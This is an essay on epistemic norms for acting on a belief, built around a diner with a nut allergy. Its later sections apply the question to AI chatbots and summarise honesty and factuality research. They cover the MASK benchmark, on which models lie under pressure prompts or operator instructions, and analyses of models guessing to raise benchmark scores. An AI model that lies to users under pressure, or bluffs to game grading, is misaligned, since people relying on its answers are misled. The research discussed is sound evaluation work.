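Someone who defends a single norm can accept nearly all these verdicts but deny that they are about the same thing. For example, a philosopher might hold that a proposition is a proper reason if and only if one knows it. She can say that Ben has an excuse for relying on the mislabelled flour, and that Nora is right to bet on the ticket but her proper reason is the odds. She can also say that the woman with the television knows that the match might have started, and that the surgeon has a further reason to check or would show a bad habit if she didn't. On this account, only knowledge determines whether a proposition is a proper reason, while the other properties bear on excuses, the act or the agent.

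In *The Unity of Reason*, Littlejohn distinguishes excuses from exemptions, which makes the appeal to excuses more plausible. An exemption removes blame by showing that someone's capacity for reasoning had broken down, as in insanity, while an excuse removes it by showing that the capacity was working. Excusing Ben therefore does not imply that his reasoning was defective, and he has little in common with the man who bricks up his windows against aliens.

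A decision theorist can defend the threshold in a similar way, by arguing that grounds, safety and calibration matter because they help people estimate probabilities. On this view, the ticket owner's bad reason is a fact about the owner and doesn't affect whether to sell.

These replies show that the argument can't rule out a single norm for proper reasons, since some of its premises are about the reason and others are about the act. (The surgeon is still a difficulty for the knowledge norm, because the obvious reason for her to check is that she might be wrong.) But both replies still rely on the other properties, though they classify them differently. Ben wants to know whether to eat, and a norm about reasons doesn't settle that. Neither does a threshold until he has a probability to compare with it. So the argument supports a more modest conclusion, that no single property is enough to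 settle every question a person has to answer before acting.

### A norm that varies, and a norm about what must be so

Another response is to keep one norm but let what it requires vary with the context, as Gerken does with warrant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Goldberg about assertion, on which knowledge may be the default requirement, but justified belief is enough in some conversations and others may call for certainty. The requirement depends partly on what the speaker and hearer can reasonably assume about each other's beliefs, for instance about how good the available information is. Someone deciding alone what to eat has no hearer, so the proposal can't simply be extended to that case. Gerken also argues, in *Same, Same But Different* (2014), that a person can be well enough placed to act on a belief but not to assert it, or to assert it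 but not to act on it.

A norm with a varying standard can fit every row of the table, but only because nobody has yet said what sets the standard in each case. For Ben, the obvious candidate is the ratio of his possible loss to his possible gain, which brings us back to the threshold.

Henning proposes that a person should rely on p in practical reasoning only if it *must* be that p. This norm doesn't mention the person's belief or knowledge. He bases it on a common kind of criticism. For example, if you set off to meet a friend at the pub without ringing her, someone may well object that she might not be there.

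Henning arrives at this norm through two problems for its rivals, both raised by the case of the man whose friend is in trouble. The first is that the man can escape a reason to help by refusing to believe in it. Henning calls this negative bootstrapping, since in ordinary bootstrapping a person would create a reason just by believing there was one. The second is what William Alston called level confusion, and it arises when the philosopher's question about knowledge keeps the man at home. Henning thinks norms of knowledge or justification invite this confusion because they usually come with a second rule, that it is reasonable to rely on p only if one has justification for believing that one meets the norm.

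Henning thinks these problems have a common source. The man wants to go if and only if his friend is in trouble, and neither his own denial nor the theory of knowledge is relevant to whether the friend is in trouble. Henning therefore requires a norm to be transparent, meaning that anything that counts for or against relying on p does so because it counts for or against p being true.

"Rely on p only if p is true" is transparent, but it implies that someone who acts on a lucky guess has reasoned as he should. Henning includes the word "must" to exclude guesses. On the traditional analysis, "it must be that p" means that p follows from what someone knows, so Henning's norm would hardly differ from the knowledge norm. He instead uses more recent accounts, such as Seth Yalcin's, on which "must" doesn't describe anyone's knowledge. To find out whether his friend must be in trouble, the man goes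 through the possibilities he can't rule out and checks whether his friend is in trouble in each of them. He would do the same to find out whether his friend *is* in trouble.

Henning gives the example of Emily, who is late for a concert and can't remember turning off the stove, which she has sometimes left on before. Given her information, it might be on, so it is reasonable for her to go back. An onlooker who can tell it is off may say she should have relied on its being off, but wouldn't blame her for returning.

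False propositions can pass Henning's test, because he thinks it can be right to rely on excellent but misleading evidence. He also notes that people say "Anna must be home now" at seven o'clock when some doubt remains. This leaves it unclear how much doubt his norm allows, and the answer can't depend on the stakes. Ann and Ben have the same information, and Ben's allergy is no evidence that the dish contains nuts. On a transparent norm, the allergy therefore can't count against relying on "there are no nuts", so either both diners may rely on it or neither may. Henning's best answer is probably that neither may. Both can then reason from "there might be nuts", and Ann eats because nuts are unlikely and would do her little harm. But then only the threshold accounts for the difference between Ann and Ben.

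### Whether action has an epistemic norm at all

Simion thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for an epistemic norm of action, as she had already argued in *No Epistemic Norm for Action* (2018). She thinks a rule about how much evidence one needs before acting is an epistemic rule only if it comes from an epistemic function. Similarly, a rule about speed isn't always a traffic rule, since prudence and morality can also require people to slow down.

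She compares inquiry to the heart. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it kept our ancestors alive, which helps explain why there are still hearts. She argues that inquiry likewise has the function of generating knowledge, because it has produced knowledge, the knowledge was valuable, and this helps explain why people still inquire. She admits that true and justified beliefs might meet these conditions too, but replies that the norm comes from the main function. This depends on knowledge being worth more than true belief, which Dutant denies.

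Simion treats practical reasoning as a form of inquiry whose function is to generate knowledge of what one ought to do. Since reasoning normally yields knowledge when it starts from known premises, she concludes that it is epistemically permissible to rely on p in reasoning if and only if one knows p. Eating breakfast has no such function, so prudence and morality govern it instead of an epistemic norm, and they may require more or less than knowledge.

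The man with the large cheque may know that the bank will be open on Saturday. If so, Simion thinks that epistemic norms permit him to reason from that knowledge, but that prudential norms forbid it and override the permission. She can also explain how bad reasoning sometimes produces knowledge. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is 0.98 when it is 0.97, and concludes that they should take an umbrella. They can know the conclusion although they didn't know the premise, just as a heart can pump blood when it isn't working properly.

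Simion's account explains why both sides have convincing cases, since knowledge can be the norm for reasoning while expected value is the norm for action. But on her account Ben's decision is a matter of prudence, and she deliberately leaves the norms of prudence to others.

Fassio (2017), in *Is there an epistemic norm of practical reasoning?*, doubts that even practical reasoning has an epistemic norm. Roughly, he thinks people should reason from the facts that count for or against their options. If it isn't raining, that is a reason to leave the umbrella at home, whether or not anyone knows it. But people rarely manage to reason from the facts without finding them out, so we criticise them for acting without knowledge. Similarly, we criticise someone who makes no effort to keep a promise, even if she happens to keep it, but this doesn't show that there is a separate norm of making an effort.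 On Fassio's view, criticisms that mention knowledge concern the means of reasoning from the facts. He thinks that calling such a requirement "epistemic" is no more informative than calling a reason to jump over an obstacle "jumpistic".

Fassio adds that we judge the means of complying with a norm more strictly when compliance is especially important. That fits the two diners well. Both should respond to whether the dish contains nuts, but Ben needs a more reliable way of finding out.

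The same dispute has spread to other activities. Andrieux (2024), in *Do Epistemic Norms of Action Matter?*, cites philosophers who argue that there are epistemic norms for gathering evidence, and even that someone can have epistemic reasons to eat a sandwich. Sceptics such as Arpaly reply that these are really practical reasons. On either view, Ben should question the chef.

### Whether belief and action share a norm

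Littlejohn disagrees with Simion about whether reasoning and action can have separate standards. He used the case of the host who mistakes petrol for gin to argue against letting belief require less than action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if belief required more than action, the host could properly act on "this is gin" but not infer from it that the bottle contains no petrol, which seems just as absurd. Littlejohn therefore accepts what he calls the Unity Thesis, which says that you can't justifiably judge that you should do something unless you have justification for doing it.

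Simion accepts a conflict of this kind. The man with the cheque is epistemically permitted to conclude that the best option is to come back tomorrow, though he ought not to do so. She compares this to wishful thinking, in which believing that your friends love you may be good for you even without evidence. But the comfort that belief gives you has nothing to do with whether your friends love you, whereas the risk of a bounced cheque affects whether coming back tomorrow is best. If the risk makes it wrong to wait, it also makes it wrong to conclude that he should wait. Littlejohn seems to be right about conclusions of this sort.

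This doesn't mean the man must give up the premise that the bank will be open. In *Norms of Reasoning*, McHugh (2024) distinguishes norms for the starting points of reasoning from norms for the step to the conclusion, and notes that a reasoner can also be at fault for leaving something out. The man may have gone wrong by leaving out how much he would lose if the bank were closed.

The Unity Thesis leaves open which standard belief and action share. Many philosophers would choose justification, in the sense of having good enough evidence. Littlejohn argues that this can't be right for beliefs about what one ought to do. His example is Don, a typical television father from around 1960. Don saves for his son's education and for a sailboat for his daughter, although she has often told him that she wants to go to college too. He sees no reason for women to go, and Littlejohn stipulates that nothing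 in Don's beliefs and intuitions would rationally lead him to a different view. Don still ought to have saved for her education, and is to blame for not doing so. If a justified belief entitles a person to act on it, Don's belief wasn't justified, even though it fitted his evidence.

One might object that the daughter's requests were evidence, and that Don wasn't reasonable at all. Littlejohn would answer that they show what she wanted, which Don already knew. Even if he is right, his argument covers only beliefs about values and obligations, as he says. He thinks mistakes about facts usually excuse people, while mistakes about values usually don't. "There are no nuts in it" is a belief about a fact, so Don's case doesn't show that Ben's belief has to be true to be justified.

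### The order of the checks

Ben needn't wait for philosophers to settle these disputes. Whichever norm is correct, he has to estimate how probable it is that the dish has no nuts and decide whether that is probable enough. The checks are easiest to carry out in this order:

1. Work out the threshold. This needs no investigation, only a list of the options and a judgment of what one could gain or lose. It sometimes ends the matter, because the choice may not depend on p at all. Otherwise it shows how thorough the remaining checks have to be.
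2. Ask what the belief rests on, whether anything counts against it, and whether sources that agree got their information from the same place. Grounds come before records because they determine which record is relevant. "The waiter read the card" calls for a different record from "the waiter guessed".
3. Look for small changes that would have made the same method misleading. Doing this before looking at the record shows which errors to look up. It also makes it less likely that one will search through the figures until some group looks bad by chance.
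4. Find out how often those errors happen, and compare any stated confidence with the source's record. This turns a list of possible mistakes into a probability.
5. Compare the cost of another check with the expected loss it would prevent. This comes last because it depends on the results of the others. If the check is worthwhile, make it and return to the second step with the new evidence. If not, choose the option with the highest expected value.

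Knowledge isn't a separate step, because people can test for it only by looking at grounds, possible errors and records. Asking "Do I know this?" is still useful at the second step, where it can expose a guess. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fantl and McGrath hold that if you know that p, it is proper for you not to inquire further into whether p. That would make knowledge the test for when to stop checking, but Ben may be unable to tell whether he knows, and the surgeon seems to know and should check anyway. Weighing the effort of another check against the harm of a mistake avoids both difficulties.

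### Ben and the dish

Ben stands to gain 10 units and lose 100,000, so he needs the chance of nuts to be below about 1 in 10,000. After the waiter's assurance, it is still 1 in 100.

Ben asks the waiter how he knows. The waiter has read the recipe card, which is up to date and lists no nuts. The allergen sheet lists none either, but the manager copies it from the cards, so Ben treats the two as one source. Nothing on the plate looks like a nut.

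He then recalls the small changes that could have made the card misleading: added almonds, or a new flour, whether correctly labelled or not. Of these, only a faulty label would also mislead someone who reads the packets.

Suppose the restaurant has tested 500 dishes whose cards list no nuts and has found nuts in five. The chef had added almonds to four of them, and the fifth contained a new flour whose packet listed nuts. These results support the figure of 0.99 and suggest that the packets are worth reading. None of the 500 dishes had a faulty label, but 500 is far too few to show that faulty labels are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Ben needs a larger record for that. Suppose the supplier's recalls put the chance at 1 in 200,000.

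The chef can read every packet, but the wait would reduce Ben's payoff by 1 unit. If the chef overlooks listed nuts one time in 500, the chance that the dish contains nuts and he misses them is 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002. Faulty labels add 0.000005, for a total of 0.000025. The expected value of asking first is therefore about 6.4 units: 9.9 from dishes without nuts, minus 2.5 for the remaining risk and 1 for the wait. Ben asks because the soup is worth 0 and eating at once is worth about −990.

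The chef finds no nuts. The remaining risk carries an expected loss of about 2.5 units, of which 2 come from the chance that the chef overlooked something and 0.5 from faulty labels. Waiting for another cook to reread the packets would lose Ben 1 more unit. If she is as careful as the chef and her mistakes are independent of his, her reading removes nearly all of the 2 units and is worth the wait. If they would both miss the same small print, it probably isn't. If she also finds nothing, only the risk from faulty labels is left. Ringing the supplier would lose Ben more than that half unit, so he eats.

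He should still keep his adrenaline pen within reach, because he is eating on the grounds that nuts are extremely unlikely but hasn't ruled them out.

Ann can stop checking much sooner. The waiter's answer puts her well above her threshold and no further check is worth the wait, so she eats.

### When the checks disagree

Some conflicts between the checks have a clear answer. If a belief is safe, or even known, but its probability is below the threshold, the person shouldn't act on it yet, so the surgeon reads the notes and Nora refuses the newspaper bet. If a belief is unsafe but the odds are known and good enough, the person can act on the odds, as Nora can with her ticket. When a source has a good overall record but a bad one for the kind of case at hand, the person should go by the narrower record, so Tess leaves the specials alone. Reliability without any evidence of it isn't enough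 for an important decision, so Norman the clairvoyant needs to see his record first.

The decision is harder when Ben finds a way he could easily be wrong but nobody knows how often it happens. Suppose he knows only that the chance of a faulty label is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Eating is worth about 9.9 units at the low end of this range and −90 at the high end, and it stops being worthwhile at about 1 in 10,000. If the whole range were on one side of that figure, he could ignore the uncertainty. Because the range includes it, he has to judge where the true chance probably lies or find someone with better figures. He faces a similar choice if the narrowest relevant record contains only a few dishes.

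The procedure also leaves open whether Ben may treat "there are no nuts" as a reason, or only "nuts are extremely unlikely". It doesn't establish what people owe one another, either. A court may have to disregard good statistics, and an oncologist may have to see the results herself before giving a patient the diagnosis, even when that wouldn't make a mistake less likely.

The gains and losses are the hardest to check, because every step takes them for granted. Don could go through all five steps and still buy the sailboat. He is right about his savings and about what his daughter wants, but he sees no value in her going to college, so by his reckoning she loses nothing if she doesn't go.

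## AI systems: what is being judged, and how truthfulness is measured

Suppose Ben types his question into the restaurant's chatbot instead of asking the waiter. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and then adjust to give answers people find more useful. The chatbot replies that the sauce is traditionally made without nuts, and Ben concludes there are none on his plate.

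People who ask whether they can trust an AI system may mean its internal states, its output, or the belief a user forms after reading the output. The internal states are the numbers the system computes on the way to an answer, which might include something like a belief about the sauce. The output here is the sentence on the screen. If cooks traditionally leave nuts out but this cook adds almonds, the chatbot's sentence is true and Ben's belief is false. If the restaurant's owner gave the chatbot the real recipe and told it to reassure guests, the information about the almonds is inside the system but not in its output.

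Most published tests measure the system's output. Ben's decision depends on his own belief, so a test result is only one of his grounds for it, and he still has to ask whether the result applies to the question he typed.

### Whether a language model believes or asserts anything

A waiter who tells Ben that there are no nuts normally believes it. Pritchard thinks we can trust an informant as a person only if they present what they believe to be true. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe it. Pritchard thinks generative AI is more like a thermometer than a liar in this respect. He thinks it isn't even a candidate for this kind of trust, because it imitates reasoning without understanding what it produces.

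Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, also rejects the popular charge that a language model's output is bullshit. In Harry Frankfurt's sense, bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, because they mainly want something else, such as to impress people. Pritchard replies that a language model has no motives at all.

But he also says that the creationist's pupils can and should rely on what she teaches them. So an informant's lack of belief doesn't by itself make the information unfit to act on. Pritchard's reason for not relying on AI is that its answers could too easily be false, and we can examine that claim without deciding whether AI has beliefs.

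Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day language models can't make assertions. Roughly, asserting something means passing on knowledge by cooperating with the listener. This requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the listener's goals properly into account and act accordingly. If someone shows us such respect in a joint activity, we owe them respect in return. We don't owe language models respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and therefore they can't cooperate or assert.

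Someone could accept that a system adapts to a listener's goals but deny that we therefore owe it any respect. Others think how knowledge reaches a listener matters more than what we call the process. Freiman and Miller point out that passengers get the same knowledge from an airport announcement whether a person or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that the knowledge reaches them in a different way, and suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks. If Almotahari is right, nobody has given Ben their word, but he may still have the information he needs, just as a reliable clock is good enough for catching a train.

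Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, leave open whether language models have beliefs, but they reject the argument that a model can't have any because it only predicts text. Predicting text is the task developers train a model to do, and knowing the task doesn't tell us how the model does it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet we keep track of the truth about some things.

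Researchers can't find out what a model believes by offering it bets, because it can't collect the winnings. But they can inspect its internal computations far more closely than they can inspect a brain. They often use a probe, a separate program that tries to work out from a model's internal numbers whether the model represents a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling such a representation a belief:

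- *Accuracy*: it is mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have the right answer.
- *Coherence*: it is roughly consistent when one rephrases, negates or combines sentences.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for different subjects.
- *Use*: it helps to determine what the model outputs.

A representation can meet each standard by degrees, and accuracy alone isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that identified true sentences well. But when Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, roughly the same as guessing. Coherence isn't enough either, because a model could represent what most Westerners believe as consistently as it could represent what is true.

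Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose judging AI systems by what they do, regardless of their internal states. The proposal, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, has three requirements. A system should be demonstrably competent, which includes distinguishing established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It should give its evidence and state the conditions under which its conclusion would fail, so that others can prove it wrong. It should also behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, for example by avoiding false statements and acknowledging the limits of its knowledge.

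This suits Ben, who needs a correct answer more than a sincere one. But testers see only some of what a system does. It may answer correctly in a test but incorrectly when a restaurant owner has told it to keep the guests happy. Its internal states would matter to Ben if they helped someone predict when it will be wrong.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish three properties. In the strictest sense, a system is *truthful* if everything it states is true, *honest* if it believes everything it states, and *undeluded* if everything it believes is true. A system that is honest and undeluded must also be truthful, because it believes whatever it states, and whatever it believes is true. But a system can be truthful without being honest, like a creationist who teaches evolution without believing it.

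The table applies the definitions to a sauce that does contain nuts, assuming for the moment that the chatbot has beliefs.

| The chatbot believes | The chatbot states | Honest | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | Nuts | Yes | Yes |
| Nuts | No nuts | No | No |
| No nuts | No nuts | Yes | No |
| No nuts | Nuts | No | Yes |

Ben gets the same dangerous answer in the second and third rows, but better information about the sauce would correct only the chatbot in the third.

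Evans and colleagues recommend standards of truthfulness, partly because a rule requiring only honesty would be easy to get around. A developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify, or train one to believe the falsehoods it is meant to spread. The paper also compares a network of AI systems to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim her colleagues know is false. The company misleads people even though she believes what she says.

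Since nobody knows every truth, their standard targets *negligent* falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. They expect the acceptable likelihood of falsehood to vary with context, as it does between Ann and Ben.

The chatbot's remark about what is traditional would pass this test, because it doesn't cover what a listener infers. Evans and colleagues suggest follow-up questions as a remedy. Ben could ask whether today's dish contains nuts, or whether a well-informed third party would find the first answer misleading.

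### Testing honesty under pressure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed one to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The procedure has three steps:

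1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal, and record what it states.
2. They ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two questions about related details. They count the answers as the model's belief only if they are consistent.
3. Another language model works out which answer to the proposition each reply gives. A program then compares the statement with the belief, which measures honesty, and the belief with the facts, which measures accuracy.

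They count a statement as a lie when it contradicts the model's belief, but not when the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Three kinds of prompt ask for invented statistics, disinformation, or the continuation of a draft that contains falsehoods. A fourth tests whether the model repeats a falsehood it has already produced, and a fifth creates a situation that favours misstating a well-known fact. In the sixth, the system's instructions contain the facts but encourage the model to tell the user a false story, much as the restaurant owner's instructions do.

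Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten for which they list exact figures, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Telling two small models to be honest raised their honesty scores by about 9 and 12 percentage points, though many lies remained.

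The automatic labels agreed with human ones on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150 examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched their labels 83.6 per cent of the time. This level of agreement is enough to show a large effect but not to separate models with similar scores. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

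In MASK, a belief is a pattern of answers. Nobody checked whether these patterns meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, and the researchers built the intention to mislead into the examples instead of testing for it. Pritchard would therefore deny that the model's false answers are lies. But even on his view, the results show that a model can answer a neutral question correctly and then give the wrong answer under other instructions, which is what Ben has to worry about.

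### Scoring short factual answers

Tests of factual accuracy are simpler. Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2022 to measure how often models repeat plausible falsehoods. Ren and colleagues recount that larger models at first did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that the trend later reversed with even larger models. A model could therefore score better because it knows more, without being any more honest.

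In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with short answers. Short answers are much easier to grade than long ones that make dozens of claims, but it remained open whether models that do well on short answers also do well on long ones. GPT-4o and Claude each scored below 50 per cent at the time. Some of the reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. A similar test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that interest many users and whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so that the facts were probably in a model's training data.

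Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, also measure whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and its instructions say that it is better not to answer than to answer wrongly. A grading model classifies each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c correct and i incorrect answers to N questions, the score is

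Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/N.

They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of incorrect answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, rather than among all questions. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high setting, got 39 per cent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. It therefore answered about 49 in every 100 questions incorrectly, which is 81 per cent of the 61 it didn't get right.

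When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Artificial Analysis has kept adding newer models, so these results are more useful for illustrating the scoring than for ranking current systems.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that we should expect some errors after the first stage of training, because many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This argument doesn't explain why a model would guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

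Their explanation is that most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, so it scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever q is above 0. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit for "I don't know".

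They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" 0, but an error would cost t/(1 − t) points. This is the action threshold again. A correct answer gains G = 1 and an error loses L = t/(1 − t), so L/(L + G) comes to exactly t, and a model should answer only if q is above t. At t = 0.9 an error costs 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and should abstain, while one that is 95 per cent sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer. (At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper gives it as 2.)

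The right penalty for any user is their L/G, which is 0.5 for Ann and 10,000 for Ben. On Ben's scale, an answer that is 99 per cent certain would score 0.99 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −99.01 points. Each point is worth 10 units to him, so this equals the loss of about 990 units that he faced when he relied on the waiter.

The Omniscience Index has a penalty of 1, so it suits someone whose threshold is 0.5. The next table shows four of the models rescored for users with other thresholds. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the published rates. Each score is the total for 100 questions, assuming the user acts on every answer and partially correct answers count as 0.

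| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0.5 (Ann) | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 14.5 | −10 | −402 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 19.5 | 0 | −312 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 20.5 | 5 | −243 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 5 | −6 | −182 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie for first if errors carry no penalty. Claude 4.1 Opus is first at a penalty of 0.5 or 1. At a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9, all four models lose points, and the much less knowledgeable Claude 4.5 Haiku loses the fewest. Someone with that threshold would do better to ignore all four on questions like these. The models might have answered fewer questions if the instructions had specified a penalty of 9, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty. No single penalty could suit both Ann and Ben, even if they use the same chatbot.

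The mathematics shows that guessing raises the expected score under right-or-wrong grading, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from developers' pursuit of high scores on such tests. Jackson and colleagues found that several models kept guessing when told not to, which fits that explanation, but other causes could produce the same habit. Training can create the same incentive more directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) warns that rewarding only correctness during training can encourage guessing. It adds a reward based on the Brier score, so that the model's stated confidence counts too.

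### How the scores can mislead

Errors in the answer key matter more as the penalty for wrong answers rises. If 2 per cent of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that always answers correctly would score 98 per cent under ordinary grading, but with a penalty of 9 its average would be 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.8 points instead of 1. Ben, who can accept about one error in 10,000, would learn almost nothing from such a test. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model used as a grader may also make mistakes, occasionally marking a bluff as correct.

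Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce the right answers without being any more reliable on new questions. Ren and colleagues kept 500 of their examples private to look for signs of this.

A low score can also be misleading. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert would be likely to answer and that leading models found hard, so an accuracy of 36 per cent doesn't mean that 64 per cent of everyday answers are wrong. A model that never answered would score 0 on their index, which by their count would place it fourth out of the 36 models they tested, even though it would be useless.

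An average score can hide weak subjects, just as forecaster A's overall record hid weak forecasts about the daily specials. Jackson and colleagues compared models in six subject areas and found that models from three companies each led in at least one, so Ben should look for the score on questions like his own.

He is unlikely to find one. The FACTS test includes only facts that stay the same or that the question ties to a date, and Marchal and colleagues complain that most factual benchmarks are similarly static. A chef can change a sauce's ingredients overnight, and a model can't have learned this morning's recipe in training. Even a perfect score would be little help to Ben if the chatbot doesn't have today's recipe, so he should find out what its answer is based on before he looks at any score.

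## AI systems: checking whether evidence supports an answer

Suppose the restaurant gives its chatbot access to the kitchen's files, and the chatbot now cites a document after most of what it states. Ben can then check whether the documents support the answer, which is a different question from whether the answer is true. The chatbot could be right that the flour contains no nuts but cite a fire certificate, or it could be wrong but cite a supplier's label that really does list none. A truthfulness benchmark would pass the first answer and fail the second. (An internalist about justification would welcome the citations, since they give Ben grounds he can read for himself.)

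A source can also be doubtful without being obviously wrong. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) audited four AI search engines and found that about 16 per cent of the sources the engines cited were AI-generated. Such a page may be accurate, but it is hard to tell where its information came from.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

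The usual way to measure support has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Find the passages cited for each claim. A claim without a citation counts as unsupported.
3. Judge whether each passage entails its claim, meaning that anyone who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim.
4. Compute the share of claims that have a supporting citation (citation recall) and the share of citations that support their claim (citation precision).

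In the third step, the passage must support the claim, not just cover the same subject. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so it is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

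The judge can be a person, a language model, or a smaller program trained to recognise entailment. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a system in which one model splits answers into claims and another checks them against the evidence. The second model doesn't see the correct answers. If it did, it might accept a claim because it was true, even if the evidence didn't support it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, describe how these methods developed. Rashkin and colleagues defined the standard the methods use, Attributable to Identified Sources, and Bohnet and colleagues automated the check in 2022 with an entailment program. In 2023, FActScore scored long answers one small fact at a time, and ALCE set the format in which many researchers still ask models for citations. That year, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half the sentences produced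 by AI search engines.

### Five claims about a sauce

Ben asks about the sauce, and the chatbot's answer contains five claims. The last column shows what a full investigation of the kitchen would find.

| Claim | Cited document | Does it support the claim? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef thickens the sauce with flour | Recipe card; allergen sheet | Yes; yes | Yes |
| The flour contains no nuts | Supplier's label | Yes | No |
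| The kitchen keeps its nuts in a separate room | Hygiene certificate | No, it records only that the kitchen passed | Yes |
| The chef followed the card today | None | – | Yes |
| The manager last revised the card in March | Recipe card; menu | Yes; no | Yes |

Three of the five claims have support, so citation recall is 60 per cent. Four of the six citations support their claims, so citation precision is 67 per cent. Four of the five claims (80 per cent) are true. The only false claim is the most dangerous one for Ben, and its citation passes the check because the mistake is in the label.

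Ben's decision to eat depends on whether the second and fourth claims are both true, so he should check those two first. He can't tell from either percentage whether they are. The chatbot could also raise its citation recall to 80 per cent by adding five properly cited claims about opening hours, which wouldn't help him decide. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, warn that citations which only repeat information from the question can skew the averages in this way.

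### What recent tests find

The Grounding part of the FACTS benchmark gives a model a document and checks whether the document supports the model's long answer. In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first of 15 models on Grounding, with 74.2 per cent. The ranking was quite different on the part of the benchmark that tests what models know from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9 per cent on Grounding and 30.7 per cent from memory, whereas OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 and 57.1 per cent. How much a model knows may therefore be a poor guide to how well it sticks to a document.

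Tests from 2026 also found that models can answer well without citing sound evidence. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest score for giving relevant answers to scientific questions (0.756), but scored only 0.417 on an automatic measure of whether the documents it cited supported its answers. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) examined the claims that three models made in six reports on the contents of phones. The evidence supported 80 per cent of Qwen's claims, 73 per cent of Gemini's and 59 per cent of Llama's. In one case all three models found all 27 of the facts they should have found, but the validity of their citations differed substantially. Six reports are too few to rank the models, but they show that complete recall doesn't guarantee sound citations.

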